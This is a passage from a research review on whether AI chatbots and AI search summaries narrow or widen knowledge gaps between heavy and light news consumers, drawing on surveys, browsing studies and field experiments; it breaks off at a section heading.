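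Prior explains knowledge gaps by selection, while the reading skill and prior knowledge that Tichenor and colleagues emphasised affect processing. Most gaps probably involve both, and a little arithmetic separates them. If U now stands for all the news a group sees, and L, as before, for what it learns from each item,

gap in learning = (difference in U × average L) + (difference in L × average U)

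The knowledge gap comes partly from selection, which is how many stories people see, and partly from processing, which is how much they learn from each. Suppose heavy news consumers see 10 stories and learn 0.5 points from each, while light consumers see 2 stories and learn 0.6 points from each. Heavy consumers gain 5 points and light consumers 1.2, so the gap is 3.8. Selection contributes the difference in stories seen times the average learning per story, or 8 × 0.55 = 4.4 points. Processing contributes the difference in learning per story times the average number of stories, or −0.1 × 6 = −0.6 points. Light consumers learn more from each story but still end up well behind because they see so few.

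News use is hard to measure. Surveys usually ask people how much news they use, but people remember this badly and may exaggerate. Researchers can instead record what people look at, or run an experiment that changes how much news they see.

### Tracking what people read about COVID-19

Wirz and colleagues did this recording for 403 people in Switzerland and 471 in Germany at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The timing suited the study because news about the virus was everywhere, and the virus was too new for anyone to have learned about it at school. What people knew had to come from recent news, conversation or official announcements.

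The less educated participants used less online news of every kind, not only about COVID-19, but learned at least as much from the coverage they did see. In the sum above, the difference in use (U) produced the gap, and the difference in learning (L), if anything, reduced it. Wirz and colleagues therefore attribute knowledge gaps mainly to selection.

The gap was in knowledge of the virus's origin, not its severity, probably because people did not need news sites to find out how dangerous it was. Schools had closed, governments were telling people to stay at home, and families talked about little else. The origin of the virus made no difference to daily life, so news about it was easier to miss.

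The pandemic also makes the result hard to apply to other news. Almost everybody had a reason to understand the virus, whatever their schooling. Ettema and Kline argued that people learn information more readily when they have a use for it, which may be why less educated participants learned so much from each article. They might have learned less from an article on bank regulation. But they would probably have seen even less coverage of it, since an ordinary topic is much easier to avoid than a pandemic.

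The study's 874 participants are also a small number once divided by country and education. Web tracking misses television, radio and print. In the Dutch panel described earlier, less educated people watched more television news than others. If the same was true in Switzerland and Germany, the education gap in total news use was smaller than the gap online.

Participants also chose for themselves how much to read. Someone with little schooling who read a lot about the virus in early 2020 may have been unusually curious, and curious people would have learned more from other sources too. This would make less educated people in general appear to learn more from each article than they do.

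Leeper's experiment on the Syrian crisis avoids some of these problems. It also divides people by their taste for news, which is closer to the difference between heavy and light consumers. Both groups learned about equally from coverage, which also suggests that light consumers fall behind mainly because they see less of it. Neither study, however, asked people to find out about something for themselves, as chatbot users must.

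### Encouraging people to search

Ulloa and colleagues' German experiment is the closest earlier parallel to asking an AI assistant about the news, because participants had to find the information themselves. The researchers could not force people to look up a policy, so they randomly assigned them to receive verbal encouragement, payment or neither. Software recorded everyone's browsing, which showed who had searched.

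The University of Konstanz's *Inequities in Online Information Seeking for Making Policy Judgments* describes the project's procedure for the first of three topics, a German plan for basic child support. Participants answered a survey about their politics and background. Four months later they gave their opinion of the plan, had about 20 hours to search online, gave their opinion again and took a knowledge test. The other two topics, the energy transition and cannabis, differed from the first in how complex and divisive they were.

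Some people who are encouraged to search don't, and some in the control group search anyway, so the researchers made two estimates. The first compares everyone who was encouraged with everyone who was not, whether or not they searched. The second estimates the effect of searching on people who searched only because they were encouraged.

Suppose 20% of the control group and 70% of the encouraged group search, and the encouraged group scores 2 points higher on the test. The average effect of encouragement is 2 points. But encouragement caused only half the group to search, since 20% would have searched anyway, so the effect of searching on those people is 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 points. This calculation assumes that encouragement raises scores only by getting people to search. Payment could break that assumption if, for example, people who expect money also try harder on the test.

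The second estimate is useful here because it describes people who would not have looked up the policy on their own. This group presumably includes many light news consumers.

When Ulloa and colleagues evened out how much people searched, the better educated and those with more civic knowledge still learned the most. If selection were the main cause of knowledge gaps, as Wirz and colleagues argue, everyone should have learned about the same amount. Getting people to look something up may therefore not be enough to close the gap.

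A search engine can return a government page, three news reports, a lobby group's leaflet and an old article about an earlier version of the plan. The reader has to judge which to open and which to believe, which is partly selection and partly processing. Someone who wants to look and could understand a good article may still learn little because they opened a bad one. Better educated participants seemed to choose and judge sources better, but Ulloa and colleagues looked for this pattern only after seeing the main results.

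The researchers claim only "some support" for the knowledge gap hypothesis from their experiment, and their samples may have been modest. *Self-directed online information search can affect policy attitudes* (2025), a companion paper about opinions, had 791 participants in its experiments on the same three topics. If Ulloa and colleagues analysed the same people and split them evenly, each of the three conditions had about 260, and comparing people by education divides those groups further. With groups of that size, only a large difference between better and less educated people would show up reliably.

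The companion paper also found that encouragement to search changed people's opinions on child support and cannabis, though not on the energy transition. Looking things up can therefore affect what people want from a policy as well as what they know about it, so the quality of what they find matters more, particularly for people who started out knowing little.

### What this predicts for AI assistants

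An assistant could take over much of the sorting that participants in the German experiment had to do themselves. A later section covers experiments that compare chatbots with search engines, which can address whether less educated people then learn as much as others. The University of Konstanz project also included a search tool built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots.

But Ulloa and colleagues had to encourage people before they searched in equal numbers. Outside an experiment, nobody pays light news consumers to look up child support, and those who prefer entertainment have no more reason to ask a chatbot about it than to open a news site. *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?* offers early support for this, reporting that better educated and younger people are more likely to use ChatGPT and that only a small share of the population uses such tools for news.

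An assistant that waits for questions gives light news consumers even fewer chances to come across news by accident than cable television did. A viewer looking for a film on cable might pass a news channel on the way, but someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe gets only a recipe. According to Haugsgjerd and colleagues, such accidental encounters may have kept knowledge gaps stable as the internet spread. AI news that arrives without a question, such as a summary above search results, is a different case.

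Better explanations do not solve this problem and can even widen the gap. Take the earlier example, in which heavy consumers saw 10 stories, light consumers saw 2 and the gap was 3.8 points. Suppose an assistant explains the news so well that everyone learns 0.8 points from each story, but each group still gets the same number of stories. Heavy consumers gain 8 points and light consumers 1.6, so the gap grows to 6.4. Both groups know more than they would have without the assistant, but people who ask more questions benefit from the better explanations more often.

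Even if an assistant explains the news well, people still have to choose to ask about it. The assistant will therefore probably not narrow the gap between heavy and light news consumers unless light consumers start asking about the news much more than they have looked for it so far.

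## Who uses AI assistants for news, and whether they replace other news

Few light news consumers use AI assistants for news so far. The people who use them most for news already follow it closely. The best international figures come from the Digital News Report, an annual survey by the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford. In early 2026, 10% of respondents said they had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main source of news.

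Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe, where people already get much of their news through platforms. *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026), a summary of the survey of nearly 100,000 people in 48 markets, reports that weekly use doubled to 14% in South Korea and 12% in Greece but stayed at 6% in the United States and 4% in Britain.

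### Who asks chatbots about the news

The Reuters Institute calls the people who get news most often "news lovers". Of these, 18% use a chatbot for news every week, compared with 7% of people who get news just once a day. Weekly use is also higher among people who are extremely interested in news (19%) than among those who are not very interested (7%). News lovers make up 22% of the people surveyed, so they account for roughly 40% of those who get news from chatbots.

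Differences by age don't fit this pattern. Young people typically follow the news less than older people, but 17% of the youngest adults use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. Chatbots could therefore help young people catch up with older people's knowledge of the news, while widening the gap between interested and uninterested people of the same age.

Estimates of how many people get news from chatbots depend heavily on the question asked. Shin (2026), in *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information*, reports that about two in ten Americans had got political information from a chatbot in the past week, three times the Reuters Institute's 6% for news. Shin's October 2025 survey of 2,954 people also counted those who came across political information while using a chatbot for something else. Of the users it counted, 33% said they had used chatbots to find information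 about politics and 44% to check or understand current events. Those groups are roughly 7% and 9% of all Americans, much closer to the Reuters Institute's figure.

The Reuters Institute found that 20% of people trust news from chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news is higher among people who use chatbots (44%) than among those who don't (17%). People who trust chatbots are several times more likely to use them for news. This link between trust and use is much stronger for chatbots than for social media, perhaps because people come across news on social media whether or not they trust it, but have to choose to ask a chatbot. Trust probably leads some people to try chatbots, and good experiences probably lead others to trust them, but a single survey cannot show how much each contributes.

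Chatbot news users most often ask follow-up questions (42%), followed by getting the latest news (35%), summarising a story (34%), checking whether a source is reliable (33%) and making a story easier to understand (30%). The order varies by country. South Koreans and Taiwanese mostly ask for the latest news, people in Britain and Canada for summaries, and Austrians for simpler explanations.

The most common reason people give for using chatbots for news is wanting more depth or explanation (42%), which suggests that they add a chatbot to the news they already follow. But 39% say that AI is faster than other ways of getting news, and people who want to save time are more likely to use it in place of another source.

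### How much more light consumers would have to learn

These figures allow rough estimates for the accounting rule, in which the change in a group's knowledge is U × L − R. They assume for now that AI replaces no other news, so R is zero. U, the amount of news a group gets through AI, is the share of its members who use chatbots for news multiplied by the number of stories each user gets that way.

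If users in both groups get the same number of stories, the average gain is proportional to 18 times the amount learned per story among the heaviest news consumers, and 7 times that amount among people who get news once a day. The gap stays the same only if the less frequent consumers learn 18 ÷ 7, or about 2.6, times as much from each story, and it grows if they learn less than that. Grouping people by interest instead gives a ratio of 19 ÷ 7, or about 2.7.

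Learning 2.6 times as much is a lot to expect. In Leeper's experiment, people who preferred other content learned about as much from coverage as people who liked news. A chatbot that doubled what less frequent consumers learned from each story, without helping more frequent consumers, would still fall short of 2.6 times.

The assumption that users in both groups get the same number of stories probably overstates how many light news consumers get compared with heavy ones. The survey counts someone who asks a chatbot one question a week the same as someone who asks twenty a day, and heavy news consumers are likely to ask more. The table shows how the result changes with the number of stories.

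| Stories per chatbot user, heaviest consumers compared with once-a-day consumers | How much more once-a-day consumers must learn from each story |
|---|---|
| Half as many | 1.3 times |
| The same number | 2.6 times |
| One and a half times as many | 3.9 times |
| Twice as many | 5.1 times |

The calculation also leaves out the people who get the least news. Somebody who watches a bulletin every evening gets news once a day but is hardly a light news consumer. Tobitt reports that the share of "casual users", the least engaged of the Reuters Institute's groups, rose from 16% in 2021 to 25% in 2026. If casual users turn to chatbots for news less than the once-a-day group does, 2.6 understates how hard it is to close the gap between the heaviest and lightest news consumers.

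Averages also hide differences within each group. If once-a-day consumers did learn 2.6 times as much from each story, only the 7% who use chatbots for news would gain. The average gap between the groups could then hold steady while a new gap opened within the less informed group.

The survey figures cover only standalone chatbots, so they miss any news that light consumers get from AI summaries in search results.

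### Using AI at all, and using it for news

The Reuters Institute's figures show that heavy news consumers use chatbots for news more, but not the reason. *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?* looks more closely, using a survey that measured people's news habits, political interest, trust in the media and attitudes to AI together. The survey covered 1,461 people in Germany, chosen to match the online population, in the two weeks before the June 2024 European elections.

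About 44% of respondents (608 people) used generative AI. Only they answered the questions about using it for political information, and 63.5% of them said they never did. So about 16% of Germans online had used AI for political information.

The researchers counted people as low news consumers if their use of 15 sources, from television to friends and family, was more than one standard deviation below average. The 95 low news consumers among the AI users used AI less often than everyone else for general political information, averaging 1.31 against 1.75 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("very often"). They also used it less as a substitute for news (1.26 against 1.62) and for information about the election (1.12 against 1.59).

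As of 2024, people who often avoided the news on purpose used AI for political information about as much as others did (1.79 against 1.66, a difference that could easily be chance).

The researchers then compared people with the same age, gender, education, political interest, media trust, sense of duty to stay informed, and attitude to and experience of AI. The difference between low consumers and others shrank by more than half on all three measures and remained statistically significant only for election information.

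Light consumers still use AI less for political news, largely because they care less about politics and trust the media less. Those differences still exist when researchers adjust for them, so the simple comparison is the right one for working out who gets news through AI. The adjusted comparison helps explain the difference, and suggests that better or cheaper AI tools would do little to attract light consumers unless something also made them more interested. But with only 95 light consumers, the survey could have missed a moderate difference unrelated to interest or trust.

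In the German survey, people with more trust in the media used AI more for political information, and this was one of the strongest relationships the researchers found. Some people see machines as more neutral than human reporters, but this result also counts against the hope that AI assistants will reach those who distrust the media.

Better educated people were more likely to use AI. They made up 39% of all participants but 53.5% of AI users, which implies that about 60% of them used AI, compared with about a third of everyone else. Among AI users, however, those with more education used it slightly less for political news. Each step up the education scale was associated with a score about 0.1 lower on each of the three measures, though the result for general political information was not quite statistically significant. The average user scored only about 0.6 above "never", so several steps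 could add up to a substantial difference.

The second result compares people with the same political interest. Better educated people tend to be more interested in politics, so in practice they may use AI for political news as much as other AI users, or more. Selection is also a problem, because in 2024 the few people with little schooling who already used AI may have been more curious than others with the same education. That difference could disappear as more people take up AI.

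Israel offers a rough test because nearly everyone there uses AI. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reports a survey from May 2026 in which 88% of Israelis, and 82% of those aged 55 and over, used ChatGPT. Differences in who uses AI for news should therefore come mostly from whether AI users turn to it for news, rather than from whether people use AI at all.

*From AI Access to AI Influence* (2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 515 Israelis. Its results on education resemble those from the second stage in Germany. On a scale from 1 to 6, people with a secondary education averaged 2.63 for using AI to follow the news, while people with a master's degree or doctorate averaged 1.96. Older people used AI less in general but slightly more for news, and they were a little more likely to use it to identify fake news.

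The Israeli age pattern is the reverse of the Reuters Institute's, in which young adults were more than three times as likely as the oldest to use chatbots for news. Some of the difference may come from the questions, since the Israeli survey asked how much people used AI tools for news, not whether they had used a chatbot in the past week. People on an online survey panel may also be more comfortable with technology than others their age. The survey did not measure how much other news people followed. If older Israelis follow the news more, as older people typically do, that habit may lead them to use AI for news more. The Israeli result would then support the Reuters Institute's finding that people who already follow the news use AI for it most.

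These Israeli differences are also small. Age, gender, education and income together explained less than 5% of the variation in how much people used AI for news. The survey did not test what people knew, so it cannot show that AI helped less educated people catch up. At most, it suggests that AI news may not stay a habit of the better educated once everybody uses AI for other things. It does not suggest that people who are uninterested in news will take it up.

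### What people ask about politics

Unlike surveys, records of chatbot conversations show what people actually ask. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 4.3 million conversations from 2023 to 2025 that users had agreed to release or had shared publicly. He used AI models to label the users' messages and checked a sample of 3,000 by hand. Politics came up in 3.9% of conversations.

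Zu defined politics broadly, including tax, benefits, immigration forms and dealings with public agencies as well as parties and elections. In the largest collection, of more than 3 million conversations, about 19% of political conversations were about policy and legislation, about 19% were about government services, and less than 5% were about elections and voting.

Of all the political messages, 64.7% were requests for information or an explanation, 13% for help with writing, and 11.8% for help with a document, such as a summary or translation. Users expressed an opinion or argued a point in only 9.4%. Political conversations also tended to be longer. In the largest collection, politics came up in 2.6% of conversations with one user message and 12.4% of those with eleven or more.

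Much of this is not news in the usual sense. Someone who asks what a letter from the tax office means is solving a problem, and a question about how a court works may have no connection with current events. But by Ettema and Kline's argument, practical requests like these could teach light news consumers something.

The records do not include users' news habits, so they cannot show whether light consumers make such requests. They also do not represent all chatbot users. One collection comes from a site where people compare AI models, and another consists of conversations that people chose to share. Politics came up in 18.7% of the shared conversations, several times as often as in the others.

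### Whether chatbots replace other news

So far the calculation has assumed that AI replaces no other news. This is probably close to true for most people, since only 1% call AI their main source. According to Tobitt, the share of people who get news from television fell from 64% in 2021 to 52% in 2026, and the share who use news websites and apps fell from 63% to 51%. These declines are mostly due to other causes. Many of the people who stopped using these sources did so before they could have used a chatbot for news, and far more people get news from social media and video platforms than from AI.

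Chatbots can add to people's news reading by leading them to articles, but may replace an article when the answer satisfies the reader. The Reuters Institute reports that 4% of people always or often click through from AI answers to news sources, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media.

The 4% who say they always or often click through are a share of everyone surveyed in 27 markets, not just of those who use chatbots for news. Only 9% use a chatbot for news, so nearly half of them say they click through that often. Tobitt puts the figure at 42%, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. The share for search engines is higher mainly because many more people use them to find news.

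People may overstate how often they click through, and "often" can mean very different things. Their reasons for clicking are more informative. Among people who click through from chatbots, 51% want more detail, compared with 59% from search and 60% from social media. Chatbot users are more likely than the other two groups to click because they want to verify the news or learn more about the source. This suggests that chatbot answers more often give people enough detail, even if people don't entirely trust them.

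The German survey appears to show that AI does not displace journalism. Heavy users of AI for news used an average of 4.49 of six kinds of journalistic source, such as television, print and news websites, while other AI users used 2.97. They also used these sources more often, averaging 2.93 against 2.12 on a scale from 1 to 6. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for political interest, trust in the media and other characteristics. Heavy users used more journalism even though the measure that identified them included a question about using AI as a substitute for news.

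But AI use and news reading can be positively correlated even when AI replaces a good deal of journalism. Suppose a heavy news consumer reads 10 articles a week, starts asking a chatbot about the news and cuts down to 8. A light consumer reads 2 articles and never uses a chatbot. A survey taken afterwards would show the chatbot user reading four times as many articles as the other person. A researcher could easily conclude that AI complements journalism, even though the chatbot led the heavy consumer to read a fifth less.

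Controlling for political interest reduces this problem but does not remove it, because people who report the same interest can still differ in how much news they read. Some people also tend to choose high frequencies for everything a survey asks about. The researchers write that they cannot tell how using AI for news affects people's use of journalism. To find out, they would need to follow the same people before and after they start using AI for news, or randomly assign who gets it.

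*Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, an article in the UCLA Anderson Review, describes a study by Nicolas Padilla, Tai Lam, Anja Lambrecht and Brett Hollenbeck that followed Americans' desktop browsing over time in 2022 and 2023, though it measured searching and browsing in general. The researchers compared 2,041 people who started using a chatbot regularly with people who had not yet started but later did.

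For about five months the new users searched the web as much as before. Their searches then fell, eventually to 21.7% below the earlier level. Searches that began with words like "how" and "why" fell sharply, but people still typed in the name of a website to find it. The researchers think people needed that time to learn which questions a chatbot answers well.

If news habits change slowly, a survey of recent chatbot users would find little displacement of other news, even if much more were to follow. The German survey gives some evidence against such a delayed effect, since people who had used AI for longer did not use less journalism. But few people in June 2024 could have used it for much more than eighteen months, and only a minority used it for news.

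Visits to the 500 most popular websites did not fall significantly, but page requests to the millions of small sites that make up the bottom quarter of web traffic fell by 41.8%. If news follows the same pattern, people will keep visiting well-known news sites and give up small ones, such as a local paper they used to find through search. The people studied were early adopters using the first chatbots, however. Newer assistants make fewer mistakes and can search the web, and *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) notes that data from 2022 and 2023 predate ChatGPT's search feature.

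AI can also increase how much news people read, at least when it is part of a news site. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) compared 10,922 readers of a news site who had AI search with a control group of 26,639 who did not. From their first search onwards, readers with AI search opened 6.8% more article text. Including the AI answers, the increase was 14.2%, from about 1,710 words per reader to 1,953. These readers also spent more time with the news.

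Nobody knows how many of those words people read. But the result suggests that R can be negative, meaning that AI leads people to more journalism instead of replacing it. That would improve public knowledge but widen the knowledge gap, because AI search on a news site only helps people who already visit the site.

### What people click on when search results include AI summaries

The best-measured evidence that AI replaces visits to other websites comes from search engines. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) used software to record the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages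 that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

Google is more likely to show a summary for long searches and questions, and people who ask a simple question might have stopped after reading the results page anyway. The pattern remained after Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the length and wording of searches and for differences between people, but they do not claim that the summaries caused it. They collected the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the searches, so they may have misrecorded whether some searches showed a summary.

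An experiment removes most of these doubts. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 to install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension hid the AI summaries for some participants, chosen at random, and moved the other results up to fill the space. Others saw Google as usual. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or were unsure.

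On searches that would normally produce a summary, people who saw it clicked on 0.38 outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people for whom it was hidden. The summaries cut clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches without any click to an outside website from 54% to 72%. The two groups behaved almost identically on searches that produced no summary, as expected if the summaries caused the difference. Agarwal and Sen later published updated figures, which put the drop in clicks at 39.8% and show that links inside the summaries brought only about 8% of all clicks.

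Summaries appeared on about 42% of searches in the experiment, so they reduced clicks across all searches by roughly 15%. People did not make up for this by searching more often. The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the very top of the page and was somewhat stronger among older people and people comfortable with AI.

The loss of clicks is probably smaller for news. The experiment covered searches of all kinds, and the UCLA Anderson Review reports that AI Overviews are comparatively rare on news searches. If a summary appeared on one news search in ten and had the same effect, clicks from news searches would fall by about 4%. Searches for the background to a story are more likely to lose clicks, since Google does show summaries for those. Someone who wants to know why two countries are at war may read a few sentences instead of opening a long explainer.

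A good summary may also teach somebody more than an article they would have closed after ten seconds, so fewer clicks don't necessarily mean less learning. Agarwal and Sen found that people were just as satisfied with their searches when the summaries were hidden, but did not test what anyone learned. They measured how much reading the summaries replace, which is only the first step towards R.

Agarwal and Sen also sent a third group to Google's AI Mode, which answers every search in a chatbot-like conversation. Many of these people removed the extension or found a way around it. Those who stayed clicked on far fewer outside websites than people who used Google as usual, but they were presumably the ones who liked AI answers best. If Google made AI Mode the standard way to search, people would probably visit other websites even less than they do with AI Overviews, though the drop might be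 smaller than among those who stayed.

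## AI news that arrives unasked, and people who avoid the news

Light news consumers rarely ask a chatbot about the news, so AI is more likely to inform them by showing them news they didn't ask for, as network television did when it had no competition. AI summaries that appear without a request could raise U, the amount of news a group gets through AI, even among people who don't look for news.

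Weeks, Lane and Hahn (2022), in *Online Incidental Exposure to News Can Minimize Interest-Based Political Knowledge Gaps*, cite an early version of this idea from the economist Anthony Downs, who in 1957 gave the example of cinema audiences watching a newsreel before the film. Later researchers thought television relaxed people and so made them less resistant to learning about things that would normally bore them. Weeks and colleagues suggest that scrolling through social media may work in a similar way.

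Television editors chose the stories, so a viewer with no interest in a pension reform still heard about it, which is another advantage that AI summaries mostly lack. A summary above search results takes very little effort to read, but its subject depends on what the person typed. Weeks and colleagues note that a search about gardening or recipes is unlikely to turn up politics, while a search about the basketball season may turn up stories about racial justice. Search summaries can therefore bring news to people who were not looking for it, but mainly when they searched for something close to the news.

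### How much news reaches people unasked

Search summaries are the most widespread form of unrequested AI news. According to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, 54% of people in six countries had seen an AI answer to one of their searches in the past week. Only 10% of people use a chatbot for news each week, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because most searches have nothing to do with the news.

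NewzDash, a company that helps publishers appear in search results, measured how often Google showed AI Overviews for different kinds of search. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026) gives the figures for March 2026. The last column of the table converts each share into the average number of searches needed to see one AI Overview.

| Subject of the search | Share with an AI Overview | Searches per Overview |
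|---|---|---|
| Breaking news and major headlines | 5% | 19 |
| National news | 14% | 7 |
| World news | 17% | 6 |
| Sport | 22% | 5 |
| Entertainment | 24% | 4 |
| Business | 37% | 3 |
| Technology | 38% | 3 |
| Health | 61% | 2 |

At these rates, someone who searches for national news once a week would see a summary about every seven weeks, while someone who searches ten times a week would see one or two a week. Search summaries therefore also deliver more news to heavy consumers, although neither group asked for them.

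The high figure for health is more encouraging. Ettema and Kline argued that people learn what they have a use for. People who ignore politics still get ill and need health information. A parent who looks up a measles outbreak may learn something about vaccination policy from the summary.

Other forms of AI news require more from the user. A browser can summarise a page only after somebody has opened it. A phone can shorten news alerts, but an owner with no news app may not receive any. Some assistants can send a morning digest on subjects that the user has chosen or often asks about, so somebody who asks about recipes and football will mostly receive items on those subjects.

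This resembles a pattern on social media, where some people come across far more news by accident than others. Barnidge, Diehl and Lane (2025), in *News “Attraction” and Digital Inequalities*, describe those who come across more as "attracting the news". An assistant that chooses stories based on a person's past questions would probably widen this gap.

### Google's limits on breaking news

Google writes in its documentation that AI Overviews "may not appear" for subjects where up-to-the-minute accuracy is critical, such as breaking stories. This wording still allows Google to show them, and it did so more often during 2026.

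In March, Search Engine Roundtable's *AI Overviews Showing For Breaking News More Often And Above Top Stories* (2026) gave examples of searches, about the baseball player Gerrit Cole and the carmaker Rivian, where the summary pushed down Top Stories, the box of links to news articles. The NewzDash figure of 5% from the same month shows that this was still unusual. In June the Reuters Institute reported that British users did not get Overviews for searches directly about the latest news.

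That same month Google began to put Top Stories inside some Overviews. Search Engine Land reports that Google has confirmed the feature for mobile users in the United States, for some questions about developing topics. *Google adds Top Stories links to many news-related AI summaries* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that by late July, NewzDash found the Top Stories box inside an Overview in roughly 15% to 17% of trending-news searches that produced Top Stories in the United States and Britain. The March and July figures come from different sets of searches, so they do not show how fast the change has been, but Google's limit on breaking news is clearly looser than it was.

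The new format also contains less AI writing than an ordinary Overview. When Press Gazette, the trade publication Tobitt writes for, searched for "Burnham social care" on 30 July, Google showed an AI-written introductory sentence followed by articles from the BBC, the Guardian and Caring Times. Without clicking, a light news consumer would learn that something had happened, but perhaps little else.

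Google uses this format most often for entertainment, at 35% of searches with Top Stories in the United States and 32% in Britain. People who prefer entertainment to politics may therefore get more entertainment news they didn't ask for.

### What people learn from news they come across

Weeks and colleagues offer the most hopeful evidence that coming across news by chance narrows the knowledge gap. They surveyed 887 Americans twice around the 2012 presidential election and another 1,056 twice around the 2016 election. In the first survey of each pair, they asked how often people came across campaign news online without looking for it, and in the second, whether each candidate supported or opposed particular policies.

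Weeks and colleagues measured incidental exposure to campaign news on a six-point scale. Among people with the same earlier knowledge, political interest and news habits, each step up the scale went with about 3% more correct answers. The published coefficients imply that each step added roughly 7% in 2012 and 10% in 2016 for people with low interest in politics, and 1% or 2% for people with high interest. Among people who almost never came across campaign news, the interested knew far more than the uninterested, but the researchers found no reliable difference among those who came across it most often.

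They note that the interested group may have had little left to learn about the candidates' positions, the ceiling effect that Ettema and Kline described. They also relied on people's memories of what they had come across, and an uninterested person who remembers seeing campaign news may be more curious than one who scrolled past it. Interested people also reported more accidental encounters than uninterested people did. The average in 2012 was 2.4 out of 6, so most uninterested people must have been well below the level at which the gap disappeared.

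In Leeper's experiment on the Syrian crisis, people who like news and people who prefer other content learned about equally. This suggests that unrequested news raises both groups' knowledge without changing the gap between them. The effect was similar whatever other content people could choose, and Leeper concluded that closing such gaps may be impossible.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Leeper ran an experiment, so he did not have to rely on people's memories of what they had seen. Weeks and colleagues studied people in their ordinary lives during a presidential campaign, when the same few facts are repeated often. Repetition helps people who missed a fact the first time but not those who already know it. Syria was a complicated foreign crisis, and even heavy news consumers probably had plenty to learn about it.

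Unrequested AI summaries might therefore help light consumers catch up on long-running stories, such as an election or a rise in the retirement age. Leeper's result is a better guide to new events, because nobody has had time to reach a ceiling in what they know about them.

Other evidence on accidental encounters is mixed. Weeks and colleagues describe a study in which researchers paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who left knew less about politics afterwards than those who stayed, which suggests people had been learning something there. But experiments that put political information on college students' Facebook pages found no strong effect on what they learned.

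In *I Feel Informed?* (2026), researchers surveyed South Korean internet users in 2022 and 2023. People who came across more news on social media felt they knew more about politics but did no better on a quiz. They were also more likely to think important news would reach them without any effort. AI summaries could encourage the same belief.

### Experiments that put news in people's feeds

Recent field experiments avoid relying on people's memory by changing what they see. In *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* (Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak, 2025), 3,395 people in France and Germany agreed to follow two new accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks in March 2024 and to turn on notifications. The researchers randomly assigned some to news accounts, such as France Info or the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, and others to accounts about cooking,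 art or film.

The people who followed news accounts learned more about current affairs than the other group. Their gain was larger by 0.12 correct answers, or about one extra correct answer for every eight people, on a quiz that had seven questions by the end. They also became better at telling true stories from false ones and trusted the news more. Unlike the South Koreans, they did not feel better informed.

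Notifications may have mattered most. Among people who did everything the researchers asked, the gain was 0.21, or about one extra answer for every five people. People who followed the accounts but did not show that they had turned on notifications had no detectable gain. Since people chose whether to turn them on, those who did may have been more diligent. But a notification puts the news itself on the screen, as an AI summary does, while a post from a news account competes with everything else in the feed.

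It is also hard to get alerts onto people's phones. Fewer than half of the participants proved that they had turned on notifications for both accounts, although the researchers had asked them to. The people who refuse alerts outside an experiment are probably the ones who follow the news least.

Two weeks of news also did not make people more interested in news or politics. Any gains would probably stop when the news stopped arriving. This was not a problem with television, because the bulletin was on every evening.

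Altay and colleagues recruited ordinary users of the two platforms, many of whom followed the news elsewhere. Wertz, Babińska and colleagues (2026) studied people closer to light consumers in *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*. They ran 48 studies in which Instagram ads gave people who do not use news verified information about climate change, COVID-19 vaccines, media literacy and election integrity, and people's beliefs became more accurate. These were quasi-experiments, in which the researchers did not fully control who was in which group, so the evidence is weaker than that from a randomised experiment. But it suggests that people who never look for news can still learn from it.

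Encouraging such people to seek out news themselves seems to achieve less. In early 2023, Wojcieszak (2024) and her collaborators ran 28 Twitter bots built on GPT-2, an early language model. For two weeks the bots replied to 28,457 users who had tweeted about sport, entertainment or lifestyle. The replies encouraged people to follow reliable news accounts, but Altay and colleagues report that users followed and liked such accounts only slightly more. An assistant that suggests reading the news would probably have a similarly small effect, so it would do better to include a sentence of the news itself.

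### How many people avoid the news, and why

People who have decided to avoid the news will not welcome it unrequested. *Why 40% of people are avoiding news worldwide?* (Singh, 2026) cites a Reuters Institute finding that about 40% of people sometimes or often avoided the news in 2025, a share over a third higher than in 2017. In Spain, the share has been fairly stable since 2024, and the University of Navarra's *News avoidance* puts it at 37% for 2026.

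People who avoid the news most often say that it is bad for their mood (39%). Other reasons are that there is too much news (31%), too much coverage of war and conflict (30%) or too much politics (29%). Some also avoid it because they distrust the media or find the news hard to follow.

AI could help people who avoid the news most by reducing the amount they see. A person who finds forty headlines exhausting may be happy with a digest of five, and would still learn the main events. An assistant can also make difficult news easier to follow if the person is willing to read the explanation.

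Softening the news to protect people's mood is riskier. *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?* suggests that AI could present news in a positive or constructive style, and an audit covered in the next section found that AI summaries already soften negative tone. A calm account of a famine can be accurate, but readers learn less if it stays calm by leaving out how many people are starving.

Of the reasons people avoid the news, distrust seems the hardest for AI to remove, because people who distrust the media also tend to use AI less for political information.

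News avoiders do not seem to have discovered these advantages yet, since those in the German survey used AI for political information about as much as everyone else. But the survey was done in 2024, when few of them can have seen an AI summary they had not asked for.

### Whether winning avoiders back would narrow the gap

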